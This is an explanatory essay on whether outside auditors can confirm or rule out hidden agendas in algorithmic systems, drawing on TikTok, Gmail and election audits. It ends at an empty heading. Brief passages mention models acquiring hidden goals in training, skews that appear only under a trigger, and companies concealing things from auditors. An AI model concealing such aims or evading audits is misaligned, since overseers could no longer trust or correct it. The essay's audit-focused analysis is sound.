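# Can outside auditors verify or refute claims that an AI system covertly pursues a hidden agenda?

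## What a claim of a hidden agenda asserts, and what an audit can observe

A hidden agenda is an undisclosed aim that steers an AI system's outputs. People may have put it there, or the system may have acquired it in training, when a developer adjusts a model's numerical settings until its behaviour scores well on some measure. People have suspected social media feeds, spam filters and chatbots of having hidden agendas. Outside auditors do much of the testing. They are academics, journalists, regulators and specialist firms who do not work for the system's owner but may have its help. Their basic method is the algorithm audit. *Auditing Algorithms*, an overview of the method, describes it as querying an algorithm repeatedly and inferring from the answers how it works inside and what effects it may have.

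An accusation against TikTok in January 2026 shows how much a claim of a hidden agenda can assert. On 22 January a mostly American group of investors took control of TikTok's US business. The group included Oracle, a software company headed by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days users complained that the app was throttling videos about immigration raids and about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026) reports that Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, then accused TikTok of suppressing criticism of Trump and opened a review. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of this. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

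### Skew, cause and intent

Newsom's accusation combines claims of skew, cause and intent. A skew is a measured difference in how a system treats two sides, whatever its cause. The claim of skew is that TikTok distributed videos critical of Trump less widely than comparable videos. The claim of cause is that TikTok's software produced the difference, so the same videos, posted by the same people to the same audience, would have done better under a different ranking. The claim of intent is that someone arranged this to help the president.

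A system's behavior can be skewed in a way that nobody intended. Someone can also order a skew and fail to get it, or order one that appears only under a trigger, a particular circumstance outside which the system behaves normally. In those cases an audit may find nothing to measure, even though the intention exists.

Even a claim of skew needs more than one example to support it. According to Black Enterprise (2026), the governor's office tried to send a direct message containing the word "Epstein" and received a warning that it might violate TikTok's guidelines. TikTok replied that it had no rule against the word and was looking into the problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom spearheads investigation into TikTok for alleged suppression of anti-Trump content*. The blocked message is a single output, and it is evidence of a skew only if other messages, containing other names,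 went through.

Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven colleagues made that sort of comparison with public posts in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They compared videos that mentioned Pretti, the immigration agency ICE, or Renee Good, whom an ICE agent had killed that month, with videos mentioning "trump" and "epstein" and with two topics that had no obvious politics, "recipe" and "oscar". On 25 January, posting on every topic fell almost to zero, and total views dropped and recovered in the same pattern. An order to bury criticism of Trump would hardly have reduced recipe posts too, so an outage explains that drop much better. The academics acknowledged that they could have missed a small number of removals, a cut in anti-Trump posts masked by a push for pro-Trump ones, or anything in private messages, where the "Epstein" warnings had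 appeared.

### Rival explanations for a skew

If an audit does find a skew, deliberate design is one of several possible explanations. Another is a side effect of optimising for engagement, the clicks and reactions that keep people on a platform. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how Facebook's feed, around 2017, gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook had not intended this effect. It noticed the problem in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. If one party's supporters are quicker to anger, a ranking like this will show that party's posts to more people even if nobody at the company prefers the party.

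Pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli accounts may also differ in what they post or who reads it. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) followed 67 political accounts through April 2026 and measured reach as views per thousand followers. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one and posted mostly in Arabic. Views grow more slowly than followers, so a per-follower measure makes the side with larger accounts look suppressed.

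A user's own history can also slant a chatbot's answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in which 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, with the memory of past conversations switched on and then off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. A Democrat and a Republican comparing screenshots could therefore find opposite slants in a system that favours neither party. Slant can also come from third parties. In a Politico magazine article quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), two news researchers complained that chatbots pass on partisan talking points as neutral news summaries. The people who wrote those talking points had an agenda, but they need not work for the chatbot's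 owner.

Measurement error can also produce an apparent skew where none exists. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded each video's view count every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they treated every reading as separate evidence, the probability of so large a gap between the sides arising by chance came out below 10<sup>-140</sup>. But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next. By their calculation, 173,050 of these readings held about as much information as 960 independent videos, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. When they used one value per account, the gap disappeared. To test the method of pooling all the readings, they randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that no real effect of politics could remain. The pooled test still found a gap in 95% of the shuffles, compared with about 4% for the account-level test.

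### Whose intention

"TikTok wants this" is shorthand, so an investigator has to work out who has the intention. It could be the owner, an employee acting alone, an intruder, or, in a looser sense of "intention," a trained model.

If the alleged agenda is the owner's, the evidence is a record of a decision, such as a memo, an approval, or the testimony of someone who was in the room. Such records do surface. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The company had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but kept about 10% of users, including the boy, on the old version as a control group. The review recorded that the protections did not reach him "by design". New York's attorney general alleges that the purpose was to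 learn whether the change reduced time spent on the app, according to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026). TikTok confirms that it runs such tests but denies that they make the platform less safe. An outsider counting videos could not have established that the omission was deliberate. The review proves that TikTok intended to withhold the feature, but not that it intended harm.

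An employee acting alone would leave a different trail. The employee might alter a ranking rule or a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives it before the user's first message), and the change log would show one person's login and no approval. Signs of an intruder would include stolen credentials, access from outside the company, or tampered training data. Approval emails, request tickets, system logs, training records and interviews with staff would help to tell these suspects apart, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the evidence that AI companies could open to auditors. But the company itself keeps most of these records, and a missing approval is consistent with either a rogue employee or an owner who gave the order by word of mouth.

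A trained model leaves no written record of its intent, so the case for a hidden agenda would rest on behaviour that keeps serving the same end when the wording and setting change, a mechanism inside the model that produces that behaviour, and something in the training that would have rewarded it. Auditors would also have to look for a human instruction and find none, since a model that follows a secret order is evidence about whoever gave the order.

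### Kinds of access

What an auditor can establish depends heavily on what the owner, the users or the law will let the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor works with | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Posts, view counts, search results or answers that anyone can collect | Whether there is a skew in what is publicly visible |
| Dummy accounts | Automated "sock puppets" that imitate users | What the system serves to a chosen type of user whose behaviour the auditor controls |
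| Data donated by users | Feeds and answers that real people record and hand over | What real people receive, and how it varies between them |
| Platform logs and experiments | Records of what the ranking displayed; users assigned at random to different rankings | Whether the system, and not its audience, causes the skew |
| Source code | The program, or a plain-language description of it | Which goals and rules the engineers wrote down |
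| Model internals | A model's weights (its learned settings) and activations (its internal signals as it runs) | Whether the model contains a mechanism that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Where a slant could have come from, including planted material |
| Internal messages and witnesses | Emails, tickets, minutes, interviews, testimony | What people knew, wanted and ordered |

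*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses broader categories of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the system's inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its code, documentation, data and internal test results.

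The rows of the table involve trade-offs, so a lower row is not always better than the one above it. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or training procedure can yield many different models, so neither reveals how the finished product behaves. Querying the product does reveal this, but black-box audits, in their words, "cannot speak to the intentions of AI developers". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) finds a similar trade-off. Code is useful for learning what a system optimises for, but the system's effects are hard to see in it, and individual engineers at a large company rarely understand how all the parts operate. Sock puppets, which researchers used on TikTok during the 2024 US election, record effects directly but only approximate a real person's experience. An auditor trying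 to prove skew, cause and intent together therefore needs outputs, a way to isolate the algorithm, and evidence from people or documents.

Outsiders most often get stuck trying to isolate the algorithm's effect. Reach depends on both what the platform chose to show and how viewers responded, and Ibrahim and Girmay say that only the platform's own logs could separate the two.

### How much a finding should move belief

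A single ratio helps in weighing any of this evidence:

P(evidence if agenda) / P(evidence if no agenda)

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a finding would be if the hidden agenda existed with how probable it would be if there were none. Multiplying the odds of an agenda before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio above 1 is evidence for an agenda, a ratio below 1 is evidence against one, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

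Suppose someone puts the probability that a platform has a political agenda at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An audit then finds that one party's posts reach more people. Suppose the probability of that finding is 0.9 if there is an agenda and 0.6 if there isn't, since engagement ranking, livelier supporters or a flawed method could also produce it. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, which raises the probability of an agenda from 10% to about 14%. The skew may be real and matter a good deal to voters, but it is weak evidence of intent because it was likely either way. An email ordering the skew would be much stronger evidence, because companies without an agenda seldom produce such emails and the ratio's denominator would be tiny.

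By the same arithmetic, a positive result from a weak method is little evidence even for the narrower claim that a gap exists. Ibrahim and Girmay's pooled test raised an alarm in 95% of cases with no real effect. Even if it had also caught every real gap, an alarm would have multiplied the odds of a gap by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Their account-level test had a false-alarm rate of 4% and a 76–89% chance of detecting a large gap, one where an account from the favoured side has greater reach than an account from the other side about four times in five. A positive result from that test would have multiplied the odds of such a gap by roughly 20.

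The account-level test came back negative. How strongly that counts against a hidden agenda depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the test would come back negative with the agenda in place and without it. The test would seldom have missed a large gap, so the result is some evidence against one. But it could easily have missed a gap half that size, and it was not designed to detect a rule that suppressed a handful of videos for one afternoon.

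### Why verifying and refuting are unequal tasks

An auditor can verify a claim of a hidden agenda by finding one just once, with evidence that innocent explanations cannot easily match. A company that wants to be cleared needs the auditor to show that no hidden agenda exists, which requires excluding every agenda, every trigger and every person who might have planted one, and no finite set of queries can do that.

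Statistical testing has the same asymmetry. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Failing to reject the presumption does not confirm it. They illustrate this with a New York City law on hiring software, whose rules call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant". If the audit presumes that the software complies, and it does comply, a significant result would be a false positive no matter how much data the auditor collects. The presumption also determines who has to produce evidence. A company has much more reason to open its records when it must prove its innocence than when auditors presume it.

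Giving auditors more access gradually narrows the gap between what a claim of a hidden agenda asserts and what an audit can observe. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes from a few weeks to a few months, relies mostly on black-box queries, and by their own account cannot detect "any intentional concealment". Only the highest level is meant to withstand a company determined to deceive its auditors. It requires tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams, and in January 2026 they judged it not yet feasible. One obstacle is confirming that the company has shown the auditors every relevant system and training run, which they call the completeness problem.

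Specific accusations are far easier to refute than general ones, because they imply something that outsiders can check. According to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), Guinaudeau told NPR that outsiders could have seen it if TikTok had stopped showing all political content in January. But subtle changes to the recommendation algorithm were "nearly impossible to detect" without more data from the company. Guinaudeau therefore had no way to check TikTok's statement that it had not changed the algorithm since the takeover.

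## Gmail's spam filter and Republican campaign mail

Many Republicans believe that Google hides their campaign emails in Gmail users' spam folders to help the Democrats. Outsiders can easily check part of this claim by opening a Gmail account, signing up for both parties' mailing lists and counting what lands in spam.

### The 2020 experiment

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied how spam filters treated campaign email during the 2020 US election. The four computer scientists, from North Carolina State University, opened 102 new accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They used a script to subscribe the accounts to the mailing lists of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. Between 1 July and 30 November, the accounts received 318,108 emails.

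The researchers left 22 accounts at each service untouched. In those accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked a larger share of Democratic emails (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%). Yahoo also marked a larger share of Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points.

The researchers used the other 12 accounts at each service to imitate users. They read every email in four accounts, kept moving all inbox mail to the spam folder in another four, and kept moving all spam to the inbox in the last four. Reading made almost no difference at any service, but moving mail made a large difference at Gmail.

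| Treatment of the Gmail accounts | Republican mail marked as spam | Democratic mail marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Inbox moved to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Spam moved to inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

Moving mail out of the spam folder in five rounds, five days apart, was enough for Gmail to let nearly all Republican email through. Doing the same in Outlook and Yahoo had little effect. If Google had wanted to keep Republican mail from voters, a filter that users could change so quickly would have been an odd choice. The filter could still have kept some voters from seeing the mail, since people seldom look in their spam folders.

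### What the filter was reacting to

The two parties might simply have written different kinds of email. The researchers could not arrange for both to send the same messages, so they used propensity score matching, a statistical method for making two groups comparable. For Gmail, they estimated the probability that an email with given features came from a Republican, then paired Republican and Democratic emails with nearly equal probabilities. One round of matching used features such as length, readability, capital letters and links. Six others used the vocabulary of topics such as fundraising and voter turnout. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points in all seven rounds, and Iqbal and colleagues concluded that the sender's political affiliation appeared to play some role.

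The matching doesn't really support that conclusion, because spam filters evaluate senders as well as messages. Two emails with the same wording can come from senders with very different records of complaints. The researchers left the sender's mail server out of the matching, arguing that the marketing firms involved were too big for a filter to penalise. Yet each party sent more than 80% of its mail through four such firms, and only two of the four were the same for both parties. The researchers also acknowledged in the published version of the study that they could not tell how much the results depended on the volume of mail or on how many other users had marked it as spam.

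The four researchers wrote that they had "no reason to believe that there were deliberate attempts" to influence voters, and suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam. One of them, Muhammad Shahzad, later told the Washington Post that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed" and objected to people picking out only some of the findings.

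The results at Outlook and Yahoo also weaken the case that Gmail's partisan gap was deliberate. Few people suspect Microsoft, or Verizon, which then owned Yahoo, of secretly working for the Republicans. If their filters could produce partisan gaps unintentionally, Gmail's could too.

### The Republican National Committee's case

In April 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees took the study to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. They argued that Google's filtering amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Biden and other Democrats. The Washington Times (2022) reported that by July party leaders were claiming the filtering had cost them $2 billion in donations since 2019, a figure they had calculated from the study.

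The RNC then sued Google in a federal court in California in October (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). This time it relied on what had happened to its own mail, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period every month from February to September 2022. The diversions tended to come at the end of the month (Courthouse News, 2025, *RNC asks to reboot email discrimination case against Google*), when campaigns push hardest for donations and sabotage would do the most damage.

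The RNC later added two allegations, which *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026) quotes from the court record. It said it had aimed its mail at people who had engaged with its emails recently and often, and who would presumably be unlikely to complain. It also said the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it sent more email as the November election approached.

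This is better evidence of intent than the 2020 study, because an innocent explanation has to account for both the monthly pattern and its sudden end. The volume of mail could explain the monthly pattern. Iqbal and colleagues found that Gmail marked a larger share of each party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more of it, with a correlation of about 0.45 for both parties. But volume alone should have raised the RNC's spam rate in November. Perhaps the RNC had improved its sending practices by then, or Google had changed something for a sender that had just sued it. Google's records of why the filter rejected each message could distinguish these explanations from sabotage.

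Google blamed user complaints, the frequency of the RNC's emails and problems with the RNC's domain authentication, which checks that a message really comes from the domain it names (The Verge, *Judge dismisses republican lawsuit against google over gmails spam filtering*). In its earlier reply to the FEC, Google (2022) had attacked the university study for not examining authentication, internet addresses or other signals that the filter uses, and for using only 34 accounts at a service with more than 1.5 billion users. The objection about sample size is weaker than it sounds, because the 22 untouched accounts gave much the same result as one another. However, none of them resembled a real person's account with years of history.

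### The pilot that let campaigns past the filter

While the complaint was before the FEC, Google proposed exempting political committees from its usual spam filter if they met certain security requirements. The commission approved the plan in August 2022. Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation* dates the trial from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023. Mailgun, an email delivery company, describes the idea as asking the recipient instead of relying on the algorithm.

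More than 100 political committees took part in the pilot, according to Mailgun. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports that Google said the RNC had not signed up. If that is true, the pilot cannot explain why the RNC's mail stopped going to spam that October.

The RNC's absence is weak evidence either way. Critics could take it as a sign that the RNC would rather keep its complaint than resolve it, but a committee that distrusted Google might also have been reluctant to join a scheme that Google ran. The number of committees that joined is also weak evidence, since they chose to take part and were probably more confident than most that recipients wanted their mail. Data on how often Gmail users reported each party's messages as spam during the pilot would be far more useful. If they reported Republican mail much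 more often even when the filter let it through, that would support Google's claim that the filter had been following its users' judgments.

### What the commission and the courts decided

The FEC dismissed the complaint by a vote of 6–0 on 10 January 2023 (*MUR #7991*). Blumberg (2023), in *MUR 7991*, sent the Republican committees the commission's reasoning. A corporate service counts as a campaign contribution only if its purpose is to influence an election. The commission found it credible that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons, and said that this would be enough even if the study had proved a disparate effect on the two parties. It noted that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why the gap appeared, and that the study showed only a correlation and made no finding about the reasons for it. The commissioners therefore saw no basis to investigate, and the cause of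 the gap remained unknown.

Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the RNC's claims in August 2023, though he called it a "close case". He held that the RNC had not plausibly alleged bad faith and that Section 230 covered Google's filtering. That federal law protects online services when they block material they consider objectionable. He gave the RNC a chance to add facts about bad faith, then dismissed the case for good in 2024. He also described the RNC's claims as "pure speculation", but he was judging what the RNC had put in its complaint. At that stage, a court decides whether the allegations would amount to a valid legal claim if they were true, and it doesn't hear evidence on whether they are.

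The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on other grounds on 16 January 2026, in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). It relied largely on the fact that the RNC was not a Gmail user. The RNC therefore could not sue under California's civil rights law as a customer facing discrimination, and it lacked the "special relationship" with Google that two of its other claims required. The judges also refused an injunction because the RNC itself alleged that the diversions had stopped in October 2022, which left no continuing misconduct to forbid. That stop was also the RNC's best evidence of intent. The judges made no finding on whether Google had been biased.

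### The dispute over fundraising links

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), revived the accusation on 28 August 2025. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he warned Google's chief executive that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice and could lead to an investigation. He cited press reports and public comments but no FTC findings. In a footnote, he added that Google employees had made their political preferences clear in the past, and pointed to a leaked video of executives upset at Trump's 2016 victory. The video is evidence of a possible motive but does not show how anyone set the spam filter.

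The press reports concerned a more specific problem. In June 2025 Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, told Google that Gmail was wrongly flagging emails with links to WinRed, the party's online fundraising platform. The firm had sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. According to Townhall, a conservative news site, the version linking to WinRed went to spam with a warning, while the version linking to ActBlue, the Democrats' platform, reached the inbox. If that account is accurate, the link alone determined whether Gmail treated the email as spam. The test was close to the comparison Iqbal and colleagues had wanted to make in 2020.

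Gmail had labeled Republican fundraising emails "dangerous" because it was using a blocklist from SURBL, a Dutch company that lists web addresses found in spam, and WinRed was on it, according to *Google scraps Gmail 'blacklist' that labeled GOP fundraiser emails 'dangerous'* (Barrabi, 2025). SURBL told WinRed on 20 August that it would take WinRed off the list. Google confirmed that it had stopped using SURBL's data after the New York Post asked about the problem that month.

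SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, told the security journalist Brian Krebs (2025) that WinRed's mail kept landing in spamtraps, which are email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. A campaign that writes to one has probably bought or harvested its mailing list. Dijkxhoorn had a product to defend, but Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company with its own spamtraps, also found that WinRed's emails hit them far more often than ActBlue's. On this account, careless senders got WinRed onto a blocklist, and Gmail then penalised emails that linked to WinRed. This could happen without anyone at Google favouring the Democrats. It would also have hurt Republican campaigns with clean mailing lists, because they used the same fundraising site.

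### The position in 2026

Gmail's warnings continued after Google dropped the blocklist. In March 2026 Inbox.GOP, a project that tracks where campaign mail lands, posted a screenshot of a warning on a Republican Senate committee's email that linked to WinRed. Townhall reported that the project also alleged a serious bias against Republicans in a report on more than 12,000 emails, and that Google denied it.

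In July two academics, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, estimated that spam filtering had cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million, during two periods of 2025 (reported in Barrabi, 2026, *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*). That is about $820 per donation, which is a lot for a first gift in response to an email, unless the total includes what those donors would have given later. In the summer period, first-time donations fell by 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, while an earlier drop affected only Outlook. A problem with the senders' reputations, or a signal that several services shared, would explain this better than a plan at Google.

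Google announced a permanent successor to the pilot on 17 August 2026, to start on 8 September. To qualify, campaigns must register with an election authority, pass identity checks and keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3% over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). But NGP VAN's *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from a technology supplier to Democratic campaigns, says that the scheme neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox. If NGP VAN is right, the scheme will be a poorer test of bias than the pilot, because the filter will still affect which messages recipients see and can complain about.

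Amanda Elliott, a Republican digital strategist, told the New York Times, in the article The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that it could still be a "put-up or shut-up moment" for people who blamed bias when the fault might lie in their own email practices. Others kept to their positions, as research on why people hold on to beliefs would predict. A spokesman for House Republicans' campaign committee said that Google's algorithm had silenced Republicans for years, and a Democratic strategist called the claim of bias false and made in bad faith. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* accepted that the filters might have been reacting to how Republicans sent their mail. It objected instead to the unaccountable power that a few companies hold over political communication, an objection that would apply even if Google had no hidden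 agenda.

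## TikTok's feed in the 2024 US election

TikTok's "For You" feed chooses nearly everything users watch, and they never see the videos it passes over, whereas Gmail users can open their spam folders and count what landed there. Researchers get around this with sock-puppet audits, in which they give dummy accounts different viewing histories, keep everything else as equal as they can, and compare what the feed shows each one.

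### How the audit worked

Ibrahim, Jang and four colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi used this method in the six months before the vote. They published the results in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

Each week from 30 April 2024, the researchers wiped 21 Samsung phones and opened a new TikTok account on each. They set up nine accounts as Democratic and nine as Republican, with three of each in each of New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three accounts were politically neutral and all in Georgia. Every account had a common American name and an age between 22 and 24. The researchers gave the phones false GPS coordinates and routed their traffic through their own servers, because TikTok might have recognised a commercial service's IP addresses.

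On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from eight channels that supported one party, spending a minute on each video. The team had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that neither party's accounts would train on more popular material. After a 24-hour pause, each account spent six days watching whatever the feed offered, at a rate of ten videos an hour and for up to ten seconds each.

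Of the 567 runs attempted, 323 were usable, meaning that the account had watched at least 150 recommended videos. The team's registered plan had set that minimum at 500 videos. Many runs failed because TikTok suspended the accounts as bots or because the Texas phones lost their connection in late July, when nobody was available to fix them. To keep the comparison even, the researchers paired accounts of opposite politics in the same state and week and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter one, which left 284,093 recommendations.

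GPT-4o and Gemini Pro then used the videos' transcripts to judge whether each video was political and whether it supported or attacked either party, and GPT-4 broke ties. Three political science students labelled 500 transcripts as a check. Fewer than a quarter of the videos had an English transcript, so the students also watched a sample of those without one. Fewer of these were political, but the political ones were divided between the parties in much the same way. Relying on transcripts therefore probably did not create the skew, though it left out videos in Spanish and could miss messages conveyed by images or tone of voice.

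### What the accounts received

Both sets of partisan accounts received more content from their own side than the neutral accounts did, as one would expect from a feed that learns from viewing. But Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more same-party content than Democratic-seeded ones, and they received more in all three states. Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing party than Republican-seeded ones did.

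| Opposing content in the political part of the feed | Democratic-seeded accounts | Republican-seeded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| Support for the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The rows add up to 17.1% and 8.1%, so the paper's "7.5% more" evidently means percentage points. In relative terms, Democratic-seeded accounts received opposing content about twice as often as Republican-seeded ones, and nearly all of the difference came from attacks.

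The researchers also scored each account's political recommendations from −1, if all of them favoured the Democrats, to +1, if all favoured the Republicans. If the feed treated the parties as mirror images, the average scores of the two sets of accounts would cancel out. What remains is the sum of the two gaps. With the slightly higher figure of 11.8 that the paper gives in its results section, that is:

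0.118 + 0.075 ≈ 0.19

The paper puts the observed skew at about 0.2.

The team labeled every attack on Democrats as Republican-aligned, but in 2024 many attacks on Joe Biden came from his left, especially over Gaza. A video urging young progressives to punish Biden for arming Israel would have been counted as Republican material shown to a Democrat. The opposing videos that Democratic accounts saw were concentrated in immigration, crime and foreign policy. Left-wing criticism might explain some of the foreign policy videos, but it is unlikely to explain the ones about crime.

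### Whether popularity explains the gap

Republican videos might have been more popular, and the feed might simply follow popularity. To test this, the team built a set of counterfactual models, 48 according to the paper's main text and 39 according to its methods section. Each model simulates a feed that selects videos by one crude rule. For a given week, it draws a random sample from the videos that the dummy accounts had seen up to then. In some models, a video's chance of selection rises with its number of likes. Others use comments, shares, views, the channel's followers or a combination, and some favour recent videos. Averaging 100 draws gives the party balance that the rule alone would have produced.

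All the models fell well short of the observed skew, and many leaned towards the Democrats. This is good evidence that TikTok wasn't just showing everybody the most popular videos, at least by the measures outsiders can see.

However, none of these models tries to predict what a particular viewer will watch, as a real recommendation system does. They also lack watch time, which may be the most important measure. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that watching a video influenced later recommendations more than liking it or following its creator, and that longer viewing had a stronger effect. Because TikTok does not publish how long people watch each video, Ibrahim and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain the whole skew. The combined public measure that most favoured Republican videos would have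 had to favour them 9.4 times as strongly as it did. That makes a hidden factor less plausible, but only TikTok knows how far the parties' videos differ in watch time.

The team also considered whether Democrats were shown these attacks because they argued in the comments on Republican videos, which would signal to the system that such videos held their attention. The comments did not support this explanation. About 8.5% of comments on Republican-aligned videos took the Democratic side, while 12.9% of those on Democratic-aligned videos took the Republican side, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures do not capture Democrats who watched an attack to the end without commenting.

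In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. This helps to explain why both sets of accounts saw more attacks than praise, but not why Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own side more than twice as often as Republican accounts did.

### Unequal training and unusual viewers

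The training channels are the weakest part of the comparison. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. Matching channels by followers and likes does not remove that difference. If TikTok groups viewers by the communities they seem to belong to, it may treat an account that has watched a day of clips from officeholders as interested in politics generally and show it arguments from both sides. It may treat an account that has watched influencers as a fan and show it more videos like theirs. Both gaps could then appear even if TikTok had no rule about parties. Training Democratic accounts on influencers alone, and Republican accounts on officeholders alone, would test this.

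Finding equivalent channels would have been hard, because the parties' supporters used TikTok differently. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), listed the largest partisan channels identified. Politicians, talk shows and news outlets dominated the Democratic list, while the Republican list had more influencers, such as Charlie Kirk and Ben Shapiro. The study also classified 75 channels as Republican-aligned and 56 as Democratic-aligned. Nobody outside TikTok knows how much Republican and Democratic material people uploaded, so a difference in supply remains another possible cause.

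Republican accounts got less training on average than Democratic ones because several Republican channels had posted fewer than 50 videos. This imbalance probably worked against the finding that Republican accounts received more same-party content, since less training should have given them less of it.

The dummy accounts also behaved differently from real users. They watched an attack on Kamala Harris for the same ten seconds as a cooking video, whereas a real Democrat might have swiped the attack away and seen fewer like it afterwards. Each account also lasted only a week. The audit therefore measured what TikTok offers young adults who have just joined and have shown a strong interest in one party, which is narrower than what its 170 million American users were seeing.

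The researchers tried to close this gap with a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds now contained more content from their own side, and they described the political content as more positive and more pro-Trump. But the survey adds little to the measurements. Its questions covered the 12 months from March 2024, so people answered after Trump had won the election and very likely taken office, when Republicans would probably have noticed more cheerful Republican videos under any ranking system. The respondents were also volunteers from an online panel, and 82% of them had a degree.

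Greenfield, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What's Political on TikTok*, examined real people's feeds instead. They found that older participants and those more interested in politics saw more videos they considered political. A participant's ideology was associated with how much they saw about gender and sexuality rights. The study measured how much politics people saw and on which subjects, so its results neither confirm nor contradict a partisan slant.

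### Whether the result would hold up

Mosnar and colleagues give some reason for caution about any single audit of TikTok. In early 2025 they spent about nine person-months trying to repeat older studies that used dummy accounts, or sock puppets, to test how the feed adapts to its users. The most influential of those studies had found that following a creator changed recommendations the most, but by 2025 watching mattered more. The results also depended on the choice of measure and on small changes in how the dummy accounts behaved. Data that TikTok released under European privacy law suggested that its system had sometimes ignored the accounts' likes and follows. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided that last problem by training their accounts through watching, and they repeated their experiment for 27 weeks. However, nobody has independently repeated their test of partisan balance, and the election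 has passed.

*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate audit, which used about 200 dummy accounts to measure how much news and politics TikTok showed around the same election. It found very little. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received on average fewer than 0.3 news videos and 1.6 other political videos per browsing session. Everyday users had posted far more of the election content than news organisations had. In the *Nature* study, by contrast, about a fifth of the distinct videos with transcripts took a partisan side. The two audits trained their accounts differently and counted differently, so these figures are not directly comparable. But if Ge and colleagues' figures are closer to ordinary use, a large skew in the political part of the feed would have meant only a few videos for most people.

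### What the audit implies about intent

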